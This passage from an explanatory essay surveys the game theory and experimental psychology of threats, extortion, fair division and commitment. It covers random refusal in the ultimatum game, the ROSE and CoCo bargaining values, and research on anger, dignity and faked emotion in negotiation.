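Threateners can use randomness too. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", where refusal creates a risk of disaster that the threatener doesn't fully control. A state may not be able to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small dispute, but it can take steps that make an accidental war more likely. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) discusses where the chance comes from if leaders still decide whether to use the weapons.

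Baumann's example shows why a smaller risk can work better for the threatener. A victim who only wants to keep as much money as possible will pay $1,000 to avoid a more than 10% chance of losing $10,000. The threatener could set up a device that has an 11% chance of pressing the button after a refusal. This reduces the threatener's expected cost from a refusal from $500 to $55. If the victim still pays one time in three, the threatener now expects to gain about $297.

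The victim therefore has to adjust its policy to the chance that the threatener follows through.

| Chance that the threatener follows through | Threatener's expected cost after a refusal | Most often the victim can pay without rewarding the threat | Victim's expected loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 | 33.3% | $7,000 |
| 50% | $250 | 20% | $4,200 |
| 11% | $55 | 5.2% | $1,095 |
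| 0% (a bluff) | 0 | Never | 0 |

The victim must refuse more often when the risk is smaller, but it also loses less by refusing. If it doesn't know how much the threatener would lose from the threat, it can be certain of not rewarding the threat only by never giving in.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four other ways a threatener can make a threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and being or appearing irrational. The first two could also make a victim's refusals believable.

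### Will the other side believe it?

Random refusal deters only those who know about the policy and believe the responder will follow it. A responder who randomly draws "refuse" would still gain by accepting, so a proposer may dismiss the policy as an empty threat, especially if the proposer can't see the draw.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how an employee who ran a risk analysis team at a financial technology company tried randomizing a threat to quit. Before a performance review, the employee told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible rating: 100% for the best, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one, and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die in private, and stayed. They had offered to let the company verify the draw cryptographically, but it didn't think this was necessary. A commenter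 warned that in most workplaces, such a policy would look like a nasty trick and damage trust. A single case can't show whether the policy affected the rating.

The law can make refusals more believable. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's observation that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims. The penalty makes paying worse for the victim, like the extra loss that would stop the shopkeeper from paying the racketeer.

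A refusal also has to be final. Suppose the proposer can make a second offer and the responder applies the rule to each offer separately. The proposer can first offer 1, which the responder accepts about 6/11 of the time, and then offer 6 if refused. The proposer then averages about 6 + (5/11) × 6 = 8.7, and the responder only 3.3. The responder could prevent this by refusing all further offers, but would then miss better offers made for a good reason, such as the proposer learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought.

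### Players who commit first

Some threateners may not care how the victim will respond. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who says it fixed its low offer before it knew who the responder would be. The responder's policy can't change this offer, so accepting it seems better than refusing at random.

Yudkowsky's answer is to treat the offer like any other. If responders made an exception for proposers who can't change their minds, proposers would have a reason to make themselves unable to, or to send someone who already was. Schelling gives a similar example, in which a firm hires a collection agency partly so that the firm itself can't hear debtors' pleas or threats. Yudkowsky does make an exception for nature. Refusing the grain from a field because the harvest was unfairly small would be silly, since refusing won't make the field yield more. But this exception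 gives threateners a reason to pass themselves off as forces of nature.

Refusing at random can lose more money than always paying if the victim treats every threatener alike. Suppose a share *z* of potential threateners would make Baumann's threat whatever the victim's policy was, and the rest would make it only if they expected to profit. A victim who always pays loses $1,000 to every potential threatener. A victim who pays slightly less than one time in three loses about $7,000 on average to each threatener in the first group and nothing to the rest, so this policy is better only if *z* is below one in seven.

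The victim and the threatener each want to commit to a policy they won't change in response to the other, so that the other has to adapt. If both commit, the victim refuses, the threatener carries out its threat, and both lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when each player can perfectly simulate the other. The threatener might foresee a refusal and drop the threat, or the victim might foresee that the threatener has bound itself and give in. Better prediction may even be a disadvantage, because a player who can see the other's commitments has to respond to them.

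Yudkowsky's case for the rule depends on logical decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its decision by reasoning about how it decides. But no formal theory settles what should happen when two such agents face each other. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks several common arguments for this view are overconfident.

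Extortion destroys value overall, so agents who don't know whether they will be threateners or victims share an interest in discouraging it, which may give victims one advantage. Baumann notes that these agents could agree to punish extortionists together, but each would be tempted to leave the punishing to the others.

### What counts as fair?

Yudkowsky's rule would work just as well with a different fair share. A responder could decide that the proposer deserves only 2 of the 12 units and, whenever the proposer keeps a larger amount *x*, accept with a probability slightly below 2/*x*. A selfish proposer would then offer 10. But if the proposer is just as sure that it deserves 10, it will offer 2, and the responder will accept slightly less than one time in five. On average, the proposer then gets about 2 units and the responder about 0.4, so they waste about 80% of the total.

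The rule therefore needs a standard of fairness that both players roughly share. One candidate is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount they add to the total when the players join in a random order. In the ultimatum game, neither player can get anything alone, so whoever joins second adds all 12 units. Each player joins second half the time, so each player's average is 6.

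Such a standard is harder to apply when players can hide what they want. In an example from Yudkowsky, a car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer, so a price of $6,500 splits the gain equally. But if the buyer pretends convincingly to value the car at only $6,000, the seller will think $5,500 is fair, and the buyer will get $2,500 of the $3,000 gain. Yudkowsky devised his rule in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give players no reason to lie about their utility functions. The rule allows some waste, in the form of refusals, so that players have no reason to exaggerate their fair share.

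Some standards of fairness reward threats. The CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, which applies to players who can pay each other, splits the highest total payoff equally, then adjusts the shares according to how well each player would do if both tried to get as far ahead of the other as possible. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that this encourages players to invent ways to hurt each other. A player who gains a new option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. If both players in Baumann's example start with $10,000, the CoCo value entitles the button's owner to a payment of $4,750, half of the $9,500 lead that pressing it would create.

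Diffractor blames the assumption that more options never make a player worse off. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car could be steered, the opponent would expect the driver to swerve some of the time.

The ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction") drops this assumption and is designed to resist threats. With two players, *A* and *B*, it imagines that one moves first and pays the other to respond in the way that produces the highest total. The payment has to leave the other player with as much as they could get by responding selfishly. If *a* and *b* are the players' strategies, the most that *A* can keep by moving first is

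$$S_A = \max_a\Big[\max_b\,(u_A+u_B) \;-\; \max_b\,u_B\Big].$$

If *B* moves first, *B* keeps *S*<sub>B</sub>, defined in the same way, and *A* gets the rest of the highest possible total, *M*. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases:

$$R_A = \tfrac12\big[S_A + (M - S_B)\big].$$

In Baumann's example, pressing the button reduces the total by more than it reduces what the victim could get alone, so the threatener can't keep more by pressing it. Each player's ROSE value is $10,000, and the victim pays nothing.

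The ROSE value is less resistant to threats that punish only some responses. Suppose Dan chooses between two venues for a party. One is worth 10 to him and nothing to Carol, and the other is worth 10 to her and nothing to him. If Carol has no say, Dan gets 10 and Carol gets 0 under the ROSE value. If she could sabotage Dan's favourite venue without losing anything herself, and make it worth −90 to him, each would get 5. Carol gains 5 from the threat, but making the sabotage more destructive wouldn't get her any more. Under the CoCo value, she would get all 10.

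When players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, so the players may still disagree about which is fair. Nobody has derived the ROSE value or Yudkowsky's rule from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

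## Do anger and a sense of fairness work as commitments?

Refusing an unfair offer costs the responder money, so a proposer may doubt that a responder who plans to refuse will do it. Anger could remove this doubt. A responder who is furious about a low offer wants to refuse it, so a proposer who knows about the responder's temper has no reason to expect them to back down.

### From Schelling's bargainer to Frank's blusher

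In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, del Corral (2015) traces the study of commitment in game theory to Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. The essay left a puzzle: the more tempted someone will be to go back on a promise or threat, the more they need a commitment and the less others will believe it.

One way to commit is to remove the tempting option, as Cortez did by burning his ships. Losing one's temper may have the same effect. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an imaginary seller who gets a low offer for a house, flies into a rage and storms out. This seller may get a better price than a calm one, because the buyer can see that another low offer would end the talks.

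Jack Hirshleifer developed the idea in a 1987 essay, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) asked which tastes a self-interested person would choose to have. He pointed out that a blush may expose a lie, but being known to blush is a great advantage when others have to decide whether to trust you. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, Frank argued that natural selection favored love, sympathy, jealousy and rage because they bind people in this way.

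For anger, the argument has four steps:

1. Retaliating often costs a victim more than it recovers, so a victim who cares only about material payoff lets the matter drop.
2. Cheats know this and pick such people as targets.
3. Anger makes a victim want to retaliate whatever it costs.
4. If cheats can see who has this disposition, they leave those people alone, who then rarely have to retaliate.

Guilt can support promises in the same way, by making them unpleasant to break. Both cases resemble the firm that likes selling, which gains from its distorted objective only because its rival responds to that objective.

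### When do retaliators prosper?

Suppose a cheat can take 10 from a business partner. The partner can retaliate, which costs the partner another 5 and the cheat 20. Most people would let it go, but a minority are retaliators, who get so angry that they always hit back.

If cheats can recognise retaliators, they cheat only calm people, who lose 10 each, and retaliators lose nothing. If cheats can't tell people apart and a share *a* are retaliators, a cheat can expect to gain 10 − 20*a* by cheating a random partner. This gain is positive as long as retaliators make up less than half the population. Cheats then cheat everyone, and retaliators end up worse off than calm people because they lose 15 rather than 10.

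Now suppose retaliators have a visible sign, such as a face that flushes easily, and calm people can fake it at a cost of *k*. If only a few people fake it, cheats avoid everyone with the sign, which makes faking worthwhile whenever *k* is below 10. The number of mimics therefore grows until it equals the number of retaliators. At that point, cheating someone with the sign brings nothing on average, and cheats do it some of the time. In equilibrium they do it with a probability *q* that makes faking no better than not faking:

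$$k + 10q = 10.$$

Retaliators lose 15*q*, which depends on how costly the sign is to fake.

| Cost of faking the sign | How often cheats target people who show it | Retaliator's expected loss | Calm person's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 80% | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 50% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 20% | 3 | 10 |
| 10 or more | Never | 0 | 10 |

Retaliators do better than calm people only if faking costs more than 3.33. In general, if the cheat takes *d* and retaliating costs the victim *c*, the condition is

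$$k > \frac{cd}{c+d}.$$

So the sign has to be hard to fake relative to what is at stake, though not impossible. A sign that protects people in small disputes may fail in large ones, where mimics have more to gain.

Retaliators won't necessarily take over the population, even if nobody can fake the sign. Suppose checking whether a partner is a retaliator reduces a cheat's payoff by 1. Once more than 90% of people are retaliators, checking loses more than it gains on average, and cheating without checking is too dangerous. Cheats then leave everyone alone, so the remaining calm people are as safe as the retaliators.

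### Is the game theory sound?

Frank also applied the theory to the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that guilt stops people from breaking a promise to cooperate. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that this part of the theory fails because it depends on what the philosopher David Gauthier called constrained maximisation, in which agents who want the highest payoff still hold back from defecting. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that no consistent mathematics can describe games that allow this.

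With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Suppose guilt about defecting is as bad for the player as losing 3. If the guilt counts towards the payoff, defecting is worth only 2, so cooperating is the best response to a cooperator and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If the guilt doesn't count, defecting is still the best response, and a player who cooperates isn't maximising their payoff.

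When the payoffs include guilt, the players are in an assurance game. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection if players feel no guilt about defecting against a defector. Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can work as commitments in assurance games, and think that Frank had found something real. But they reject the idea that an emotion is a private inner state that binds its owner. They see emotions as social signals that depend on cultural conventions for their meaning, and that people use to settle which game they are playing. For example, two people who have each shown that they would feel guilty can expect to be in an assurance game, and can cooperate.

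Distinguishing material payoffs from objectives answers much of the objection. The players who feel guilt face a prisoner's dilemma in money and an assurance game in utility, and these two descriptions are consistent. But the assurance game's second equilibrium, mutual defection, remains a problem for the theory, because guilt doesn't secure cooperation unless each player also expects the other to feel it. Anger in the ultimatum game doesn't have this problem, because someone who would rather have nothing than accept an insulting offer has only one best response, which is to reject it.

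### Refusing out of dignity

People may also refuse a profitable offer without anger. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (Athanasiou, London and Zollman, 2015) describes a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour. He has no work today and will otherwise spend the day watching television, which he doesn't enjoy. A wealthy neighbour who knows this offers him $6 an hour to move a sink. The plumber would have accepted $25, but he finds $6 demeaning, so he refuses.

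Athanasiou and colleagues call someone who puts dignity above any price a Kantian, and someone who wants only money a Hobbesian. Kantians can stay calm while refusing a low offer. They prefer to refuse both before and after the offer arrives, so they aren't binding themselves in advance as Schelling's bargainers do. A Hobbesian can't get the same result by adopting a rule of refusing low offers, because a smart proposer would treat the rule as an empty threat.

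In their model, a proposer divides a dollar with a responder who is a Kantian with probability *a*. Kantians refuse any share below *r*, and Hobbesians accept anything. The proposer can offer *r* and keep 1 − *r* for certain, or offer nothing and keep the whole dollar with probability 1 − *a*. Offering *r* is therefore at least as good whenever *a* ≥ *r*. For example, if Kantians refuse anything below 30 cents and make up 30% of responders, every responder gets 30 cents, including the Hobbesians. If only 29% are Kantians, the proposer offers nothing.

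Hobbesians who receive offers therefore have a financial reason to encourage a sense of dignity in other people. The reason is weaker for those who also make offers, but Athanasiou and colleagues calculate that an entrepreneur who makes the offer in 70% of their dealings still benefits from Kantians if the deals in which they receive the offer are three times as lucrative. They also argue that a community of Hobbesians might want to write the Kantian view into law, for instance by banning some insulting offers that both sides would profit from.

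If the same two people meet more than once, a Hobbesian may refuse low offers to pass for a Kantian, much as an ordinary chain store fights to pass for a fighter. Suppose there are two rounds and *a* is below *r*. In the equilibrium that Athanasiou and colleagues describe, Hobbesians refuse insulting first offers just often enough that a refusal raises the probability that the responder is a Kantian to *r*. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a refusal is then *a*/*r*. The proposer expects a total of 2 − *a* − *a*/*r* from offering nothing in the first round, and 2 − *a* − *r* from offering *r*, so offering *r* is better when *a* is above *r*². If *r* is 30 cents, everyone gets an acceptable first offer as long as Kantians make up more than about 9% of responders. The Hobbesians' strategy works only if there are some real Kantians to imitate.

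Some evidence suggests that self-respect matters. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people who tend to have positive feelings, and few negative ones, rejected more unfair offers. This is surprising if people refuse because they can't control bad feelings. The researchers suggest that these people may think they deserve more. But the result is a correlation, so something else about cheerful people could explain it.

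### Anger, brain scans and brain damage

In laboratory ultimatum games, the smallest offer responders will accept is typically more than 25% of the total, and most proposers offer between 30% and 50%, according to a summary by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025). Responders reject offers of around 20% about half the time.

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey et al. (2003) looked for signs of emotion behind these refusals by scanning the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10. Each person believed that ten offers came from ten different people and ten from a computer, although the researchers had fixed them all. Participants accepted every equal split. They rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them.

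Unfair offers from people increased activity in the anterior insula, a region that other studies have linked to anger and disgust. The increase was larger for $1 offers than for $2 offers, and people with a stronger response in this region rejected unfair offers more often. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep to a goal, also rose but didn't predict how often they accepted unfair offers.

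These results fit the idea that anger drives refusals, but they don't establish it. The correlation between insula activity and acceptance was −0.45, so differences in activity account for only about 20% of the variation in acceptance between people in this small sample. The insula also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so activity there doesn't show that someone is angry.

Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients rejected offers of $1, $2 and $3 out of $10 more often than comparison groups did. Koenigs and Tranel concluded that the region helps people regulate their emotions, which suggests that the patients refused because they couldn't control their anger.

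Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, favored a different explanation, that these patients seemed to refuse unfair offers because money they couldn't see meant little to them. In most ultimatum experiments, participants see the money only as a number on a screen and receive it later. The researchers gave seven patients the game in this form and again with the offered cash in an envelope in front of them. The patients rejected unusually many unfair offers when the money was only a number. The cash raised their chance of accepting an unfair offer by an estimated 54 percentage points, and they then behaved much like everyone else. They reported no more anger than the comparison groups, and among the patients whose sweating the researchers could measure, unfair offers didn't increase it as they did in healthy people.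 The patients also responded the same way to computers and people.

A predictable refusal has the same effect on a proposer whether it comes from anger, dignity or indifference to money, but its cause affects what would weaken it. An envelope of cash would make these patients easier to exploit, but Moretti and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to healthy people. Similar damage may also weaken guilt, the emotion that is supposed to support promises. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* reports that six patients with damage to this region showed less guilt in their choices.

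Ordinary people also differ in how firmly they refuse unequal splits. According to *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, people with more cognitive control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, accept more of these splits and earn more as a result. This helps them once an offer has been made, but a proposer who could recognise them in advance would offer them less.

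Emotional arousal doesn't always make people refuse more offers. In *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017) studied bargaining with an opponent who is about to become more powerful. A player who thinks ahead may reject a decent offer now, because the opponent can't promise not to demand more later. People did reject offers for this reason, but those who were more aroused, as measured by how much their skin sweated, were less likely to think so far ahead, so arousal made them easier to bargain with in the short run.

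### Refusing when nobody will know

If people refuse unfair offers only to punish the proposer or to influence later offers, they should stop when refusing can do neither. The impunity game tests this by letting the responder refuse their own share while the proposer keeps theirs. In the private version, the proposer never learns of the refusal.

Yamagishi and colleagues, in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), found that 60–70% of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses, 30–40% rejected them, and the rate was similar in the private version. A wish for equality can't explain refusals in the impunity game, because they make the split even less equal. They conclude that emotions such as anger and moral disgust lead people to ignore the immediate consequences,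 which gives them a reputation in the long run for not putting up with unfairness.

But the experimenters could still have known who refused. In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) removed this possibility for some participants. Students took an envelope into a cubicle, took the money out or left it inside, then sealed the envelope and put it in a ballot box. The table shows how many left an offer of 2 yuan out of 10. The students believed a real person had made the offer.

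| | Proposer would learn of the refusal | Proposer would not |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watched | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watched | 52.6% | 31.3% |

The refusal rate rose to over half when either the proposer or the experimenter would know, but almost a third still refused when nobody could find out. Confusion about the rules probably explains only a few of these refusals. When Ma and colleagues asked the students in the fully private condition about other offers, 35.9% said they would refuse 2 yuan and only 7.6% said they would refuse an equal split.

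In contrast, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found that responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. They may have been angrier because they couldn't do anything about the unfairness. Participants played 48 rounds with changing partners, and real proposers chose between an equal split and keeping 80%. Only the responders knew which game they were playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. If anger were enough to make people reject offers, they should have rejected more in the impunity game.

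These results are hard to reconcile. Yamagishi and colleagues had attributed an earlier finding of few refusals to instructions that didn't use the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues did use them. Repetition may matter, since refusing on principle costs more over many rounds than in one. But in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, 15 people played ten rounds in a scanner and still rejected about 45% of unfair offers, with activity in the right anterior insula.

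People can also refuse without much emotion. In *Are Irrational Reactions to Unfairness Truly Emotionally Driven?*, Civai and colleagues (2010) asked people to respond to offers for themselves and on behalf of someone else. Participants rejected unfair offers in both roles, but their skin responses showed increased emotion only when they rejected offers made to themselves. Together with the results from Buskens and colleagues, this suggests that anger is neither necessary nor sufficient for a refusal. For some people, anger seems to work as the theory predicts, since they refuse with no audience and nothing to gain. Many others seem to refuse to punish or reduce unfairness, and they stop when refusing would do neither.

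### Can people see who will refuse?

The disposition protects a particular person only if others recognise it before they act. Researchers have tested this much less than refusals.

Reed and DeScioli describe the closest test, an experiment in which pairs of people talked freely before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers recorded their faces and counted their smiles, separating felt smiles, which also involve the muscle around the eyes, from contrived ones. People who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners weren't significantly more likely to cooperate after seeing more felt smiles. Either the partners didn't trust the smiles, or they did and saw a chance to take advantage of a cooperator. Some other experiments have found that people cooperate more with those who smile at them.

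Contrived smiles also predicted cooperation, which doesn't fit well with the claim that an honest sign has to be involuntary. But people who meant to defect in this experiment may not have bothered to fake a smile, and more of them might if the stakes were higher.

The evidence on anger is weaker still. In another experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, an actress's angry face made an outrageous demand more effective. This shows that people react to an angry expression and that a trained person can produce a convincing one on request, but not that people can tell who would really refuse. Buskens and colleagues used electrodes to measure activity in responders' frowning muscles, and it didn't predict who would reject an unfair offer. Even a proposer who could see every frown would have learned little from it, and the frown comes only after the offer, too late to influence it.

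A person's past behaviour may be a better guide than their face. In the trust game described earlier, first players who could see how often a partner had cooperated used that record to decide whom to trust. A record of refusing bad offers is also expensive to fake, because a faker gives up money with each refusal.

### The disposition or its visibility?

Proposers don't have to know which responders will refuse a low offer if they know that refusals are common. Suppose a proposer with $10 can offer an equal split, which everyone accepts, or offer $2 and keep $8 if the responder accepts. The $2 offer earns the proposer more on average only if responders refuse it less than 37.5% of the time.

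| Rejection rate for offers of about 20% | Proposer's expected earnings from keeping $8 | Expected earnings from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (Buskens and colleagues) | $5.33 | $5.00 |
| About 50% (the typical figure that Sanfey et al. give) | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 60–70% (Yamagishi and colleagues) | $2.40–$3.20 | $5.00 |

At the two higher rates, a selfish proposer does best to offer half to everyone. Real proposers seem to take refusals into account. Buskens and colleagues note that people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, in which the responder can't refuse. At the lowest rate, however, unfair offers remain profitable even though each person who refuses one gives up $2.

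The proposer's belief that a responder might refuse protects the responder. When refusals are common enough, even a responder who would secretly accept anything gets $5. Otherwise proposers make insulting offers, and a responder who refuses them gets nothing. If proposers became much better at reading people, responders who would refuse could get fair offers even as a small minority, and those who would accept anything would lose their protection.

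## Does appearing angry or unpredictable win concessions?

A responder who would accept any offer still gets a fair one if the proposer thinks they might refuse a low one. An agent may therefore gain by looking angry, even if it isn't committed to refusing low offers. Psychologists have tested whether people concede more to an angry negotiator than to a calm one, and political scientists have asked whether leaders gain by seeming crazy.

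### An angry buyer on a screen

*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes three experiments in which students in Amsterdam played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and bargained by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract. In the first experiment they could earn up to 760 points, which bought tickets in a lottery for about $40. The buyer was a program that made the same offers to everyone. After some rounds, the students read a note about what the buyer planned to offer next, and believed that the buyer didn't know they could see it. Some notes added that the student's offer had made the buyer angry, and others that the buyer was happy with it.

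Over six rounds, the 128 students in the first experiment lowered their demands by an average of 210 points for an angry buyer, 173 for a buyer who showed no emotion and 122 for a happy one. The 37-point difference between anger and no emotion was about 5% of the total available. Students with an angry buyer became angrier themselves but still conceded more.

The second experiment, with 103 students and a maximum of 840 points, varied how much the buyer conceded.

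| Buyer's own concessions | Points conceded to an angry buyer | Points conceded to a happy buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 208 | 166 |

The students seem to have treated anger as evidence of how much the buyer would concede. When the buyer conceded little, the students thought an angry buyer had a tougher limit than a happy one, and this guess accounted for part of the difference in their concessions. When the buyer conceded a lot, they had less need to guess, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Anger worked here as manipulation through information, since it changed only what the students believed about the buyer.

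In the third experiment, 77 students saw both the buyer's private notes and the messages the buyer openly sent them. The table shows the average number of points they demanded. Lower numbers are better for the buyer.

| | Buyer sent happy messages | Buyer sent angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer privately angry | 465 | 532 |
| Buyer privately happy | 541 | 522 |

Students lowered their demands in response to a buyer's private anger only when the buyer's messages were friendly, so an angry buyer did better by hiding the anger than by admitting it. Van Kleef's explanation is that open anger frightened the students and distracted them from the more informative notes. Students might also ignore angry messages from a buyer they knew to be happy, because the anger was obviously a tactic, but that doesn't explain why admitting real anger did worse than hiding it.

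People do seem to concede more to an angry opponent than to a neutral one. A second team repeated the study in 2017 and found almost the same pattern, according to *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 67 papers and found a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.26 after a correction for unpublished studies. At 0.26, the average person facing an angry opponent concedes more than about 60% of people facing a neutral one do.

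### Mood swings

*The advantages of being unpredictable* (Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in which people conceded more to a negotiator whose emotions changed than to one who stayed angry. If anger won concessions by making a negotiator look tough, constant anger should have worked best.

- In the first, pairs negotiated face to face, and one member of each pair either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. According to Rice Business' *Crazy Like A Fox*, these were postgraduate business students discussing a joint venture, and a script kept their proposals the same in both conditions.
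- The second was another phone sale against a simulated buyer. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* reports that the students made up to five offers on three issues, and that the buyer's messages were always angry, always happy or alternately one and the other. Students conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one, and most to the one whose mood kept changing.
- In the third, people read about a negotiator who was either consistently angry or alternated between anger and disappointment. They conceded more to the second, so the effect doesn't depend on mixing in a pleasant emotion.

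In all three experiments, people facing a counterpart whose emotions changed felt less control over the outcome, and this feeling statistically accounted for their larger concessions. In an interview for INSEAD Knowledge's *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating*, Sinaceur says that people dislike the uncertainty and concede to end it. Switching from happy to angry worked better than the reverse.

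This kind of unpredictability differs from a mixed strategy, which makes an agent's next action hard to predict. In these experiments, a script or program fixed the negotiators' offers, and only their mood changed, often alternating so regularly that an attentive opponent could have predicted it. A student who looked only at the offers, and not the messages, would have had no reason to treat the moody buyer differently.

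Sinaceur similarly advises people in this position to set their targets before the talks begin, take a break if the other side's behaviour unsettles them, and remember that the emotion may be an act. Rice Business adds that mood swings probably won't move someone who already has a good offer elsewhere, and may work less well in a long relationship than in a single deal.

### Faked anger

A negotiator who wants to use anger as a tactic usually has to fake it. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, tested whether faking works. In one of their experiments, students selling a used car watched an actor's recorded offer, believing he was a buyer talking to them by video. In different versions of the recording, the actor made the same offer neutrally, with a faked angry expression, or after making himself angry by remembering something that had really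 angered him.

Students demanded less from a buyer who had made himself feel angry than from a neutral buyer, because he seemed tougher. When the buyer only put on an angry face, they demanded more than they did from the neutral buyer, because they trusted him less. A face-to-face experiment also found that faking anger in this way led to higher demands.

Anger therefore passes part of the test for an honest signal, since a poor imitation backfires. But the convincing actor's anger came from an unrelated memory, not from the offer, so it didn't indicate whether he would walk away from the deal. Someone who can summon real anger at will can get the benefits of a temper without being committed to walking away. In the earlier example of retaliators and mimics, this would make the sign easy to fake.

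Hideg and van Kleef (2017) found in *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* that faked anger reduced trust and raised demands only among people who are uncomfortable with contradictions. Which emotion a negotiator fakes also matters. In experiments that Ye, Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) reported in *So You Want Me to Believe You’re Happy or Angry?*, people were more willing to give a bonus to an opponent who hid anger behind happiness than to one who was happy and pretended to be angry.

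### Weak positions and revenge

Anger can also backfire when it is or seems genuine. Wang and colleagues found that its effect depended heavily on who had more power. People with little power conceded 0.88 standard deviations more to an angry opponent than to a neutral one, while powerful people conceded no more. When the angry negotiator was the weaker party, the other side conceded 0.65 standard deviations less. Each of these figures rests on only two or three comparisons, so their exact size is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because a weak negotiator's anger isn't much of a threat if the other side would lose little by ending the talks.

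The effect may also depend on culture. Wang and colleagues found a clear effect in Western samples, but no significant effect in the four comparisons from Eastern samples.

Negotiators who win concessions by appearing angry may also be worse off later, because anger can make the other side want to retaliate (Yip and Schweinsberg, 2017). In Wang and colleagues' analysis, anger raised people's desire for revenge by 0.59 standard deviations compared with a neutral expression, and lowered their opinion of the angry person by 0.91. Both effects are larger than the effect on concessions. Experiments that end with the bargaining don't measure how people later act on these feelings.

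### Two real people and real money

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which one side was a computer program or a person working for the researchers. Jang and Bottom, in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, examined the designs of 142 studies from an earlier review. They report that 85% used such an opponent, 6% tied people's pay directly to the outcome, and 20% included any interaction after the bargaining.

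Each of these choices could make anger look more useful than it is. A program doesn't get angry in return or become less generous when the other side does. When only points or lottery tickets are at stake, people lose little by conceding some to end an unpleasant conversation. And if the experiment ends when the deal is signed, a seller who resents the deal has no chance to retaliate by doing the work badly.

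Jang and Bottom had 66 pairs of real people negotiate for cash over a software package. The researchers asked some buyers to express anger and the rest to stay neutral, and paid them up to $2.50 for doing it convincingly. Angry buyers won no significant concessions.

The pairs then negotiated over how to pay for the work, and the seller decided how much to invest in it, which the buyer couldn't find out. Investing the minimum of 5,000 points gave a 50% chance of a high-quality product, and investing the maximum of 8,500 raised this to 80%. A high-quality product was worth 30,000 points to the buyer, and any other was worth 10,000. A seller who invested the minimum saved 3,500 points but reduced the product's expected value by 6,000. Anger lowered sellers' trust and damaged this second stage, so angry buyers ended up with less.

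The study may understate what strong anger can do, because many buyers barely expressed any. Independent raters gave the angry group an average of only 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 11 of the 37 angry buyers whose ratings Jang and Bottom report earned none of the bonus. Reluctance to express anger also limits the tactic. In further studies, people found sending angry messages unpleasant, generally thought faking anger was unethical, and often said they were unwilling to do it.

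*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from four studies. Faked anger brought little benefit during the negotiation and a lasting disadvantage afterwards. The experiments with simulated opponents are good evidence that people read anger as a sign of toughness, but much weaker evidence that a negotiator will benefit overall from deciding to act angry.

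### The madman theory

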